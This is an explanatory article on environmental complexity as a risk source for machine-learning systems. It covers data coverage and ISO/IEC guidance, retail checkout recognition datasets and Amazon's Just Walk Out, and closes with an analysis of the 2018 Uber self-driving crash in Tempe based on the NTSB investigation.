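# Environmental complexity as a risk source: why training data cannot cover the open road

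## Why a complex environment is a source of risk

In artificial intelligence (AI) risk management, environmental complexity means the variety of situations an AI system can meet in use, and how far its developers can know that variety beforehand. The system's operating environment is everything outside it that can affect what it senses or what it should do. A factory sorting machine's environment is a conveyor belt, some lamps and a known set of parts, while a driverless car's is the public road, including the weather, other traffic, roadworks, animals and objects that have fallen off lorries. Such systems get most of their abilities from recorded examples and far fewer from rules that engineers wrote, so they may be unprepared for situations the examples leave out.

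The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) treat a complex environment as a source of risk in its own right in Annex B of *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023). The complexity of the environment determines the range of situations a system has to handle. Developers must identify all the relevant situations and make sure that their training and test data cover them. They can fully understand the environment, and prepare the system for every state it can encounter, only if the environment is simple and predictable or somebody controls it. Otherwise, they understand it only partially and cannot assume that they have considered everything relevant. ISO and IEC give autonomous driving as an example. This uncertainty is the source of risk, and they want designers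 to take it into account.

According to the same annex, machine learning is particularly good at complex environments, so engineers choose it for tasks like driving, where nobody can list what it will face. Steimers and Schneider (2022), writing about occupational safety in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, similarly observe that AI makes sense for tasks that no classical technology can do, and that those tasks tend to be complex. They advise developers of safety-related systems to check whether they need machine learning at all.

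A second standard, ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Its Annex C covers environments in one sentence, again with driving as the example: where the range of situations is broad, there "can be uncertainty on the performance and therefore a source of risk". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) reproduces this sentence. CEN, the European standards committee, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text.

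The case for environmental complexity as a risk source rests mainly on an argument about how these systems learn. Both annexes are informative, meaning that they offer guidance and add no requirements, and neither passage gives any measurements. Their agreement also counts for less than it might seem to, because one subcommittee (SC 42) prepared both standards, and Steimers and Schneider compared their own list of risk sources with work in progress in one of its working groups. Steimers and Schneider also checked their list against fatal accidents of recent years, on the premise that a risk assessment based on it would have had to address the technical faults that investigators found. They concluded that the list lacked only hardware, which they added. This test was retrospective, and its premise was fairly generous.

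### How a model learns from examples

To train a model to decide whether a camera image contains a pedestrian, developers collect a large number of images, and people label each one as containing a pedestrian or not. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program feeds the model an image, uses a formula called the loss function to measure how far the output is from the label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces this error. After millions of such steps, the model gives mostly correct outputs for the images in the training data.

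A lookup table could do as much. What developers want is generalisation, that is, correct outputs for images that played no part in training. To estimate how well a model generalises, they hold back part of the collection as test data and count the errors on it afterwards. (Often they hold back a further part, the validation data, for choosing between versions of the model.)

A model's test score is a good estimate only for new images that resemble the collected ones. Test images usually come from the same cars, cities and months as the training images, so a kind of scene that the collectors never recorded is missing from both sets, and a model can score very well despite the gap. This is presumably why ISO and IEC mention test data alongside training data when they write about coverage.

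Their technical report on functional safety, TR 5469, explains the mechanism in more detail. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly. India has adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report states the problem bluntly: "What is not in the data cannot be learned." It adds that a model will probably learn what is in the data, though not always perfectly.

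A pedestrian detector generalises to people and coats that appear in none of its training images, so the first sentence is too strong if taken literally. It works better as a claim about information: if nothing in the data separates two kinds of case that need different responses, more training on the same data gives the model no basis for telling them apart. How much carries over from recorded cases to unrecorded ones is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about driverless cars is over the answer.

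The report also notes that machine learning lacks the written specification used in ordinary software, where engineers state what the program must do and testers can trace each statement to the behaviour it calls for. The choice of training data and loss function takes its place. There is no written requirement to stop for a person in a wheelchair, so if images of wheelchairs are missing, reviewers have no document that would show the gap. Repairs are also harder to check, because images added to address one risk can change the model's behaviour towards others, and nobody can test each repair separately.

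A safety case needs some account of how completely the environment has been covered. According to TR 5469, developers seek completeness through an extremely detailed specification, data that cover the whole environment, or both. Steimers and Schneider hold that nobody can analyse an environment as complex as a public road accurately and completely, so the specification will inevitably be vague and incomplete, and the real conditions of use may fall outside its limits. Data collectors who work from an incomplete idea of the road will miss the same things, unless they happen to record them by luck.

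### Closed domains and open environments

A scenario is a short stretch of events in the operating environment that calls for a response, such as a cyclist crossing at night in rain. Coverage is the share of the scenarios a system will meet that its training or test data represent, weighted by how often each one occurs. A closed domain is an operating environment whose possible states someone can list and control in advance. An open environment keeps changing, and nobody can fully list its possible states.

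Steimers and Schneider explain the difference using the state space, the set of all conditions the environment can be in. The state space of "workpieces this robot may grip" is small because a manufacturer can specify each workpiece completely, whereas that of "human being" is very large. In an open environment the state space also grows over time, and they expect that even a model that generalises very well will fail to react appropriately to some states. Inputs can move away from those in the training data, for example when the seasons change the light or a new version of a sensor changes the signal. Engineers call this data drift. A data set that covers its environment well one year may therefore cover it less well the next.

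An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on. Steimers and Schneider mention a system built to identify people in photos on social networks. In a workplace, it may fail to recognise workers in protective equipment because its training data contained nobody dressed like that. A model can fail on such inputs while still giving a confident answer. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the border between two regions is called the decision boundary. Where training examples are dense, the model usually classifies inputs far from the boundary correctly. Where there are few or no examples, the data do not fix the boundary's position, so an input's distance from it does not indicate whether the answer is right.

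Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that a model outputs what is most likely given its training data, so its mistakes can seem nonsensical to a person and still be predictable from the way it works. One remedy would be a model that detects inputs it cannot handle. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describe this as an open problem that many groups are studying.

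The other common response is to restrict the environment. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. Those limits, called its operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions it is designed for. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, suggests starting with a small set of conditions that engineers have tested and adding to it as the system matures. An ODD reduces the range of situations the system can meet, but it can't rule out unexpected ones. For example, limiting the system to "dry streets in this suburb, by day, below 50 km/h" excludes snow and motorways, but it can't exclude a sofa in the road.

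### Counting road scenes

Simple arithmetic shows why nobody covers a road by working through a list. Describe a scene by 12 features, such as weather, light, road surface, road layout, the nearest road user and what that road user is doing, and allow each feature 5 values. The number of combinations is

5¹² = 244,140,625,

or about 244 million. A camera that recorded a different combination every second, without a break, would need over seven and a half years to get through them. A thirteenth feature with 5 values would make it nearly 39 years.

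The figure of 244 million overstates the difficulty. Many combinations are physically impossible or harmless, and many others call for the same response. Models also generalise across combinations. A detector that has learned from cyclists in daytime rain and on dry nights may well cope with a cyclist on a rainy night. Suppose, optimistically, that trouble only ever comes from two features acting together, like rain and darkness. Twelve features make 66 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the data need to contain just 1,650 combinations. Since every scene shows 66 of them at once, a few dozen well-chosen scenes could include them all. The real requirement could fall anywhere between a few dozen scenes and 244 million, depending on how the model generalises, which the count does not measure.

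The figure is too low in another respect, because the list of features is incomplete. If "nearest road user" can be a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car, a lorry or an animal, there is no entry for a child on a toy tractor, or for a vehicle that goes on sale next year. Developers can check their data for listed combinations that have no recordings, and then record them. They can't do this for a feature that nobody thought of, because no combination on the list includes it. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, has a category for scenarios of this sort. The figure also counts only snapshots, while a scenario unfolds over time. Two snapshots in a row allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ sequences, though most of those could never happen.

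Scenarios also differ enormously in frequency. The long tail consists of the many kinds of scenario that are each rare but together come up regularly. If there were 10,000 such kinds and a car met each on average once in 10 million miles, any one would look negligible, but the car would meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. A developer who wanted examples of all 10,000 would have to search for each separately.

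### Two definitions of risk

How a complex environment affects risk depends on the definition of risk, and standards bodies use two. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC 42001 uses nearly the same wording and describes uncertainty as a lack of information about an event, its consequences or its likelihood. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which safety standards for machinery and medical devices build, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A note in ISO/IEC 23894 warns that the difference often causes confusion. ISO/IEC 42001 allows an organisation to adopt the Guide 51 definition if its sector does.

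On the ISO 31000 definition, incomplete coverage is a source of risk as soon as it leaves developers unsure how the system will perform, whether or not anybody ever comes to harm. This is the sense in which the two annexes use the term. The Guide 51 definition asks for more. Somebody has to connect the missing scenarios to injuries and say how probable and how severe those are. If one reads "combination" as multiplication, which is common though the guide does not require it, the risk per scenario met is

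R = Σ p(s) · f(s) · h(s),

where the sum runs over all scenarios s, p(s) is how often s occurs as a share of all scenarios met, f(s) is the probability that the system fails in it, and h(s) is the average harm from such a failure. The sum splits into a part for scenarios that the data represent and a part for those they do not. If coverage is C, the shares p(s) in the second part add up to 1 − C.

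Suppose, as an illustration, that coverage is 99.9%, and that a system fails once in a million scenarios of the kinds in its data and once in a hundred of the others. In 100 million scenarios, it will fail about 100 times on the familiar kinds and 1,000 times on the rest. Gaps in the data then account for most of the failures, and more data of the right sort would help a great deal. But if the system fails once in 10,000 familiar scenarios, those produce about 10,000 failures, and the gaps still produce only 1,000. Coverage is 99.9% in both cases, so it does not show which source of failure is larger. It also leaves out h(s), so a missing scenario that ends in a scratched bumper lowers coverage as much as an equally frequent one that ends in a death.

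With enough test data, developers can estimate the first part of the sum. For the second part, they have no recordings from which to estimate f(s) or h(s), and if nobody has thought of a scenario, they have no s to put into the formula. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation's management must still approve accepting the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures have been applied. This risk includes whatever the second part contributes.

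## A fixed product catalogue: an environment that can be listed in full

A shop checkout that recognises products by camera is about as close to a closed domain as a commercial AI system can get. The customer puts the shopping on a counter, a camera takes a picture, and a model lists the products and their prices. The operator decides what the shop sells, where the camera hangs and how bright the lamps are, so developers can plan what the training data must cover before they take any photographs.

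Suppose the shop sells 200 products, and the developers want each one from 24 viewpoints under 5 lighting settings. They need

200 × 24 × 5 = 24,000

images. At one photograph every two seconds, this takes a little over 13 hours. The plan also works as a checklist with 120 entries per product, and anybody can look up whether the data contain the small oat milk from behind under the evening lamps. A new product means 120 more images. (For road scenes, the same kind of multiplication gave hundreds of millions of combinations, and the list of features was still incomplete.) If the 24 viewpoints come from a turntable, they are 15 degrees apart, and the model has to generalise to the angles in between. Developers can test this too, by photographing some of the products at those angles.

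### From single products to full baskets

For *RPC*, Wei, Cui and colleagues (2019) bought 200 products, including instant noodles, drinks, tissues and stationery, and photographed one item of each on a turntable. Four cameras at different heights took a picture every 9 degrees, giving 160 views. Boxes and bags look different underneath, so the researchers turned those over and repeated the process. The Retail Product Checkout (RPC) data set contains 53,739 of these single-product images.

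For the test images, they imitated a till by placing random selections of the products on a white board 80 centimetres square, in any position, and photographing the board from above. They took 30,000 of these photographs, with 3 to 10 items in the easy baskets, 10 to 15 in the medium ones and 15 to 20 in the hard ones. Their main measure, checkout accuracy, is the share of baskets for which the model's entire list of products and quantities is correct.

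Every product in the baskets was also in the training data, but a detector trained only on images of single products got just 0.01% of the baskets right. Its counts for the medium baskets were off by nearly 20 items on average. Those baskets hold at most 15 items, so a count of zero would have been closer. The paper gives no accuracy for products on their own, so we don't know how far accuracy dropped, but very little of what the detector had learned carried over to the baskets.

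The checklist covers individual products, but a scenario at a checkout is a whole basket, in which packets hide parts of each other, lie at odd angles and cast shadows on their neighbours. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose 5 different products out of 200, without counting the ways to arrange them on the counter. Wei and colleagues accept that nobody can photograph all the combinations, so they tried to generate the missing variety by computer. The table shows the share of baskets that the detector then got completely right.

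| Training images | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single products only | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Pasted baskets | 18.49% | 6.54% | 2.91% | 9.27% |
| Pasted baskets, restyled | 63.19% | 43.02% | 31.01% | 45.60% |
| Both kinds of pasted basket | 73.17% | 54.69% | 42.48% | 56.68% |

To make the pasted baskets, a program cut the products out of their photographs and put random selections on a plain background, overlapping but never more than half hidden. For the restyled version, the researchers ran these pictures through CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to convert images from one style to another, to make the light and shadows resemble those in real checkout photographs. They added no products and used no labels from real baskets. Arranging the products in groups raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, and restyling the pictures added another 36. The detector's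 accuracy seems to have depended heavily on differences in light and shadow that would never stop a person from recognising a packet of noodles.

The best detector failed more often on hard baskets than on easy ones mainly because the hard baskets held more items. If a model gets each item right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 12 items in a basket right only 54% of the time. Wei and colleagues attribute the difficulty of large baskets to overlap and clutter, but the best detector made about 7 or 8 counting errors per 100 items at all three difficulty levels.

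Later systems have done much better. On RPC-Dataset's *RPC-Leaderboard*, a public table of results under the original training conditions, the detector DPNet scores 80.51% and CommNet v2 scores 93.11%. Detectors that also learn from 6,000 of the real basket photographs have since reached about 97.6%, so they still make a mistake on roughly one basket in 40. Most of this progress was possible because the catalogue is closed. Developers with a picture of every product can generate as many basket images as they like, and they know that no product is missing.

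### Where the closed domain leaks

The operator controls the list of products but not the products themselves. A manufacturer can redesign a box, or print a football on it for a month, without the catalogue entry changing. New products also arrive constantly. This is manageable if somebody tells the developers. In one simulation on RPC, researchers trained a detector on 183 of the products and added the other 17 later. It got 97.0% of baskets right before the addition and 96.6% afterwards, on the full range. The extra training needed pictures of the 17 new products, so it doesn't help with a product that goes on sale before the developers have pictures of it.

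Larger catalogues contain more products that look alike. *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (2026) tested how well models match real photographs of products to the pictures in a catalogue of 2,155 products. The paper's own model, trained for this task, was right on its first guess for 96.6% of air fresheners and deodorisers but only 51.5% of motor oils, presumably because the oil bottles differ in little more than the small print. The right oil was among its first five guesses 86.5% of the time. A shop can therefore list every product it sells and still have a camera system that confuses some of them.

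Recognition also depends on how the camera sees the product. *PRISM* (2025) used pictures from real shops of people dropping items into a trolley. SigLIP, a general-purpose image model, compared these with six reference pictures of each product, and its top match was correct 38.6% of the time. This score is for single items, and the models were trained differently, so it isn't directly comparable with the RPC results, but a moving packet in somebody's hand is clearly harder to recognise than one on a white board.

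Fruit and vegetables have no fixed appearance. No manufacturer can fully specify what a pear looks like, and customers change how pears look by putting them in plastic bags. Skoltech's *Researchers create the world's largest dataset for smart checkouts* (2025) describes PackEat, a set of photographs of produce in bags, in overlapping heaps and on untidy counters. PackEat helps developers cover more of this variety, but the ways produce can look still cannot be listed in full.

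Customers also put down things that were never in the catalogue, such as phones, umbrellas and sandwiches from the shop next door, and they reach across the counter while the camera is taking its picture. An ordinary classifier can't handle these cases, however much work goes into the 24,000 images, because it can only answer with a product the shop sells.

### A classifier that can answer "none of these"

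An ordinary classifier computes a score for each of the 200 products, converts the scores to percentages that add up to 100, and returns the product with the highest percentage. If someone puts a phone on the counter, the classifier might return "chocolate bar" at 90%, because it has no entry for "something else" and the percentages only compare the products with each other.

Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave this problem a formal treatment in 2013, under the name open-set recognition. An open-set classifier must identify inputs of the known kinds and reject inputs that belong to none of them. They called the region of possible inputs far from all training examples "open space". A standard classifier that separates chocolate bars from other products with a single boundary claims everything on one side of it for chocolate bars, however far away, including a good deal of open space. Scheirer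 and colleagues proposed to count this as a risk and to choose the classifier f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ · R_E(f),

where R_O is the share of the region accepted as chocolate bars that lies in open space, R_E is the error on the training data, and λ sets the balance between the two. Their own classifier added a second boundary parallel to the first and accepted only inputs that fell between them.

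A classifier that rejects more foreign items, meaning those outside the catalogue, also rejects more of the shop's own products. Suppose that 1 item in 500 is foreign, and that the classifier rejects 95% of foreign items and 1% of catalogue items. Out of 10,000 items, 20 are foreign, and the classifier catches 19 of them, but it also rejects about 100 catalogue items. If each customer buys 12 items, staff would have to help roughly one customer in nine, usually because the classifier had wrongly rejected a catalogue item. The operator can make the classifier less strict, but it will then mistake more foreign items for catalogue items and charge a few more customers for products they did not buy.

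Rejection also works better for umbrellas than for new packaging, because an umbrella looks unlike anything in the training data. If a new flavour of crisps comes in a bag almost identical to the old one, a classifier is likely to accept it as the old flavour. A threshold strict enough to reject the new bag would also reject many crumpled bags of the old flavour.

What the system does after a rejection matters as much as the rejection. Steimers and Schneider recommend that a system whose uncertainty is high should ask a person to check. They add that a robot working next to people would first have to move its arm to a safe position. A checkout doesn't need to move anything, because the shopping can stay on the counter until somebody has looked at it. The worst likely outcome is an annoyed customer.

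### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out system replaces the checkout counter with cameras and weight sensors that register what customers take from the shelves, and it charges them after they leave. The product catalogue can still be listed in full, as in any other shop, but the customers are less predictable. They stand in front of each other, change their minds and put products back on the wrong shelf. Gérard Medioni, who led the scientists behind the system, said in an Amazon article that "determining who took what" was harder than people think.

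How much of this work people did is disputed. DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites a report by The Information that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. The report also said that more than 1,000 remote employees labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system had failed. Amazon (2024) called reports that people watched shoppers from afar "erroneous". It said its staff label real and synthetic shopping data to improve the models, and do not watch live video to produce receipts. In Tabla's *Amazon walks out on self-checkout technology*, a spokesperson acknowledged that staff may check a small minority of visits in which the system is not confident. Dilip Kumar of Amazon told GeekWire that human involvement had fallen as the algorithms improved.

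These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Employees could have checked recordings after customers left without watching live video, and the rate could have fallen a long way between mid-2022 and 2024. But Amazon gave no rate in its reply, so it's hard to tell how far. If the reported figure is even roughly right, people were still involved in most sales several years after the first shops opened, even though Amazon had chosen the catalogue itself.

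When Amazon introduced a new model in July 2024, it explained that the old one had analysed a customer's movements, the product and the quantity one after another. In "unusual or novel shopping scenarios", such as when bad lighting or another shopper obscured the camera's view, the old model could take a long time to reach a confident answer and sometimes needed manual retraining. The new model analyses the data from all the sensors together. None of the difficulties Amazon listed involved a product missing from the catalogue.

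The system has also moved towards smaller shops. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon was removing it from its Fresh grocery stores, where customers would instead use a trolley that scans items. Amazon said that people on a big weekly shop prefer a running total, and that Just Walk Out suits places with a curated selection where customers buy a few things quickly. It was also developing new sensors so that shops could offer a greater selection, which suggests that the technology had been limiting the range. In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close its own Go and Fresh shops, while over 360 locations belonging to other companies continued to use the system, many of them in places like stadiums and hospitals. Shops close for many commercial reasons, so the closures are poor evidence about the cameras. Still, the system remains in use in places such as stadium kiosks, where a short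 menu makes the environment more closed than a supermarket.

### Changing the task so that a short list is enough

Engineers can sometimes get a closed domain by redefining the system's task. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that works alongside people and must not reach for them. They write that a deep learning model can already enforce this rule fairly reliably, but that the task is very complex because the model has to recognise people in gloves and helmets, people bending down, and a hand whose owner is out of view. They suggest instead allowing the arm to grip only certain workpieces, so that the model has only a short list of objects to recognise.

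The rewording changes what happens when recognition fails. Under the first rule, the arm may grip anything unless the model detects a human, so a person it fails to recognise is in danger. Under the second, the arm does nothing unless the model recognises a workpiece. It stays idle when it encounters an unfamiliar glove or any other unfamiliar object, provided that the model can classify it as "none of these". The developers no longer need data on every kind of human hand, but they do need to test whether the model ever mistakes a hand for a workpiece.

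Steimers and Schneider hold that the new rule still meets the original goal. This is true of gripping, but the short list does not stop the arm from hitting somebody who is leaning over the table while it reaches for a permitted workpiece. A person may also be holding the workpiece. The factory would need a further measure, such as a limit on the arm's speed or force.

This method works only if the list of permitted objects is short and refusal is safe. It also helps if refusal causes little disruption, since the arm will sometimes refuse unnecessarily. Parts of driving come close to meeting these conditions. Governments publish the official traffic signs, so a model can learn them from a catalogue, although it will also encounter handwritten signs and police officers directing traffic by hand. A car docking with a charging point has only one kind of socket to find and can stop if it doesn't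 find it.

For driving as a whole, the rule "do not hit a person, an animal or an object" could be replaced with "drive only where the road is empty". This has the real advantage that the car would need no list of obstacles, and would stop for a sofa without having to identify it. But unlike a workpiece from a fixed catalogue, empty road varies in appearance. It can be wet, patched, covered in leaves or striped with shadows, and a cloud of steam or a drifting plastic bag may look solid to a sensor. A car that brakes for all of these will get hit from behind, so on a fast road stopping isn't always safe either.

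A more serious difficulty is that the road has to stay empty until the car gets there. At 50 km/h, with one second to react and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 3 seconds and 28 metres to stop. In 3 seconds, somebody walking at 1.4 m/s covers more than 4 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. A car that avoided every space a pedestrian could reach in time could not drive at normal speed down a street with people on the pavement. To keep moving, it has to predict who is likely to step out. It must therefore tell a child chasing a ball from an adult waiting for a bus, so it again needs a long list of things to recognise.

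At 10 km/h the same car stops in about 1.4 seconds and a little over 3 metres, and the pedestrian covers only 2 metres in that time. The reworded rule is workable at this speed for a self-parking car or a shuttle on a private site, but few people would pay for a taxi that slow.

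## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian the design had not considered

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

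Driving conditions were fairly easy. The road was dry, most of the street lights worked, and Uber had mapped the route in detail. The company's rules allowed testing there at night and at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. The crash therefore happened inside the system's operational design domain (ODD), which set no limits on what other people might do. Herzberg was 380 feet (116 m) from the nearest crosswalk. The central reservation had signs telling pedestrians not to cross, but it also had a decorative strip of brick that looked like a footpath.

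### How the software predicted movement

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object they detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path, partly from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally expected to continue along that lane. The software also used the object's tracking history, the record of where the sensors had already detected it.

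When the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's tracking history and treated the object as new. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary and did not consider them obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use the person's measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

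### The last six seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 10 feet out from the central reservation and the car was 350 feet (107 m) away. The table shows how the software interpreted the sensor data on her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
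| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
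| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Almost every time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new, motionless object, although the sensors had been following her across the road the whole time.

The lost history doesn't explain everything. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying her as a bicycle, so it had up to a second of history in which she was moving sideways. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, presumably because that was the goal it gave to bicycles there. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. This plan made sense only if she was standing still, and 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible.

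Early reports differ slightly. Fortune (2018), reporting the preliminary findings, says the system determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact, and that it first classified the pedestrian as an "unknown object".

### Why neither the car nor the operator braked in time

Uber had limited how hard the software could brake. The software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back its braking for one second, a step called action suppression, to check that the hazard was real and give the operator a chance to take over. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would otherwise lead to violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, the software sounded an alert and began to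 slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

In Tempe, the suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system alerted the operator when the suppression began. But according to the NTSB report, the alert came when the suppression ended, a fifth of a second before impact.

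Suppression alone probably made little difference, because the limits on braking were so tight. At 5 m/s³, brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking immediately, within those limits, would have reduced the car's speed by about

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s,

or 8 mph. The car would probably still have hit Herzberg, at around 35 mph. The actual speed was 39 mph, since the car was already slowing down for a right turn.

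The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it took control. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. In Volvo's simulation, braking began 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome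 seems to be due to Volvo allowing its system to brake hard.

With both of these out of action, preventing the crash depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, most of the time the sensors were tracking Herzberg. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. When police re-enacted the scene at the same time of night, the officer driving could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet (194 m) away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

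Uber had weakened this safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each car had two employees, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both tasks to a single person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. It banned operators from using phones, and caught 18 of them breaking the ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anybody had checked those of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research has repeatedly found that people monitor an automated system less carefully the more reliably it works, which the NTSB calls automation complacency.

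### Foreseeable, and left out

The NTSB found that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). ISO 21448 separates known from unknown scenarios, and jaywalking was a known one. The design therefore left out a scenario that people knew about, rather than one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

Uber did not design its software to account for jaywalkers, although it trained its operators to expect them. The training included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies that stepped out away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, with their cameras recording. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections,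 away from crosswalks, and called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

Uber's recordings very likely included jaywalking, but recordings help only if someone acts on them. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) cites an analysis of the crash that found undue pressure to deliver a working system and delays in learning from road data because there was too much of it.

A defender of the coverage explanation could reply that "jaywalking" is too broad a description, since a person pushing a bicycle across several lanes at night is much rarer than a person crossing away from a crosswalk. A classifier trained on few such examples might well switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", as this one did. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because the NTSB's account does not describe the classifier's training data.

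### What would have prevented the crash

One way to judge how much the omitted scenario mattered is to correct one failure at a time and leave the others in place.

If Uber had changed only the specification, so that objects classified as pedestrians could have the goal of crossing anywhere, it would probably have made no difference, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB report is not quite consistent about why. One passage states that it was because she was away from a crosswalk, which would mean that omitting that goal also caused the classification failure. A later passage treats these as separate problems, and the report describes no mechanism by which the lack of a crosswalk would change an object's class.

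If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path from her velocity, even without the new goal, and that might well have been enough. Keeping her tracking history each time the classification changed would also have helped, though the second in which the software classified her as a "bicycle" suggests that the goal could outweigh the history.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash even with the same software. Based on Volvo's simulation, the car's own emergency braking would probably have prevented it too, if engineers had first solved the interference problem. Gaps in coverage may therefore explain why the software misjudged Herzberg, but they don't explain why that error was fatal.

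The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

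This statement does not mention the software's errors. The NTSB expects a system under development to make mistakes, and holds that the risk depends on the safeguards around it. Putting the operator first is still a little odd, given the NTSB's own view that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. Uber had given her that job and left her to do it alone. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and a probable cause is not a legal verdict. As Ryan et al. record, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

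### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It again put two employees in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department.

The new software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing at any point on the road, and it kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. Uber removed action suppression, raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³, and let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. At the new limit, 1.2 seconds of braking would slow the car by about 16 mph, twice as much as before. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on because Uber had moved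 its own radars to another frequency.

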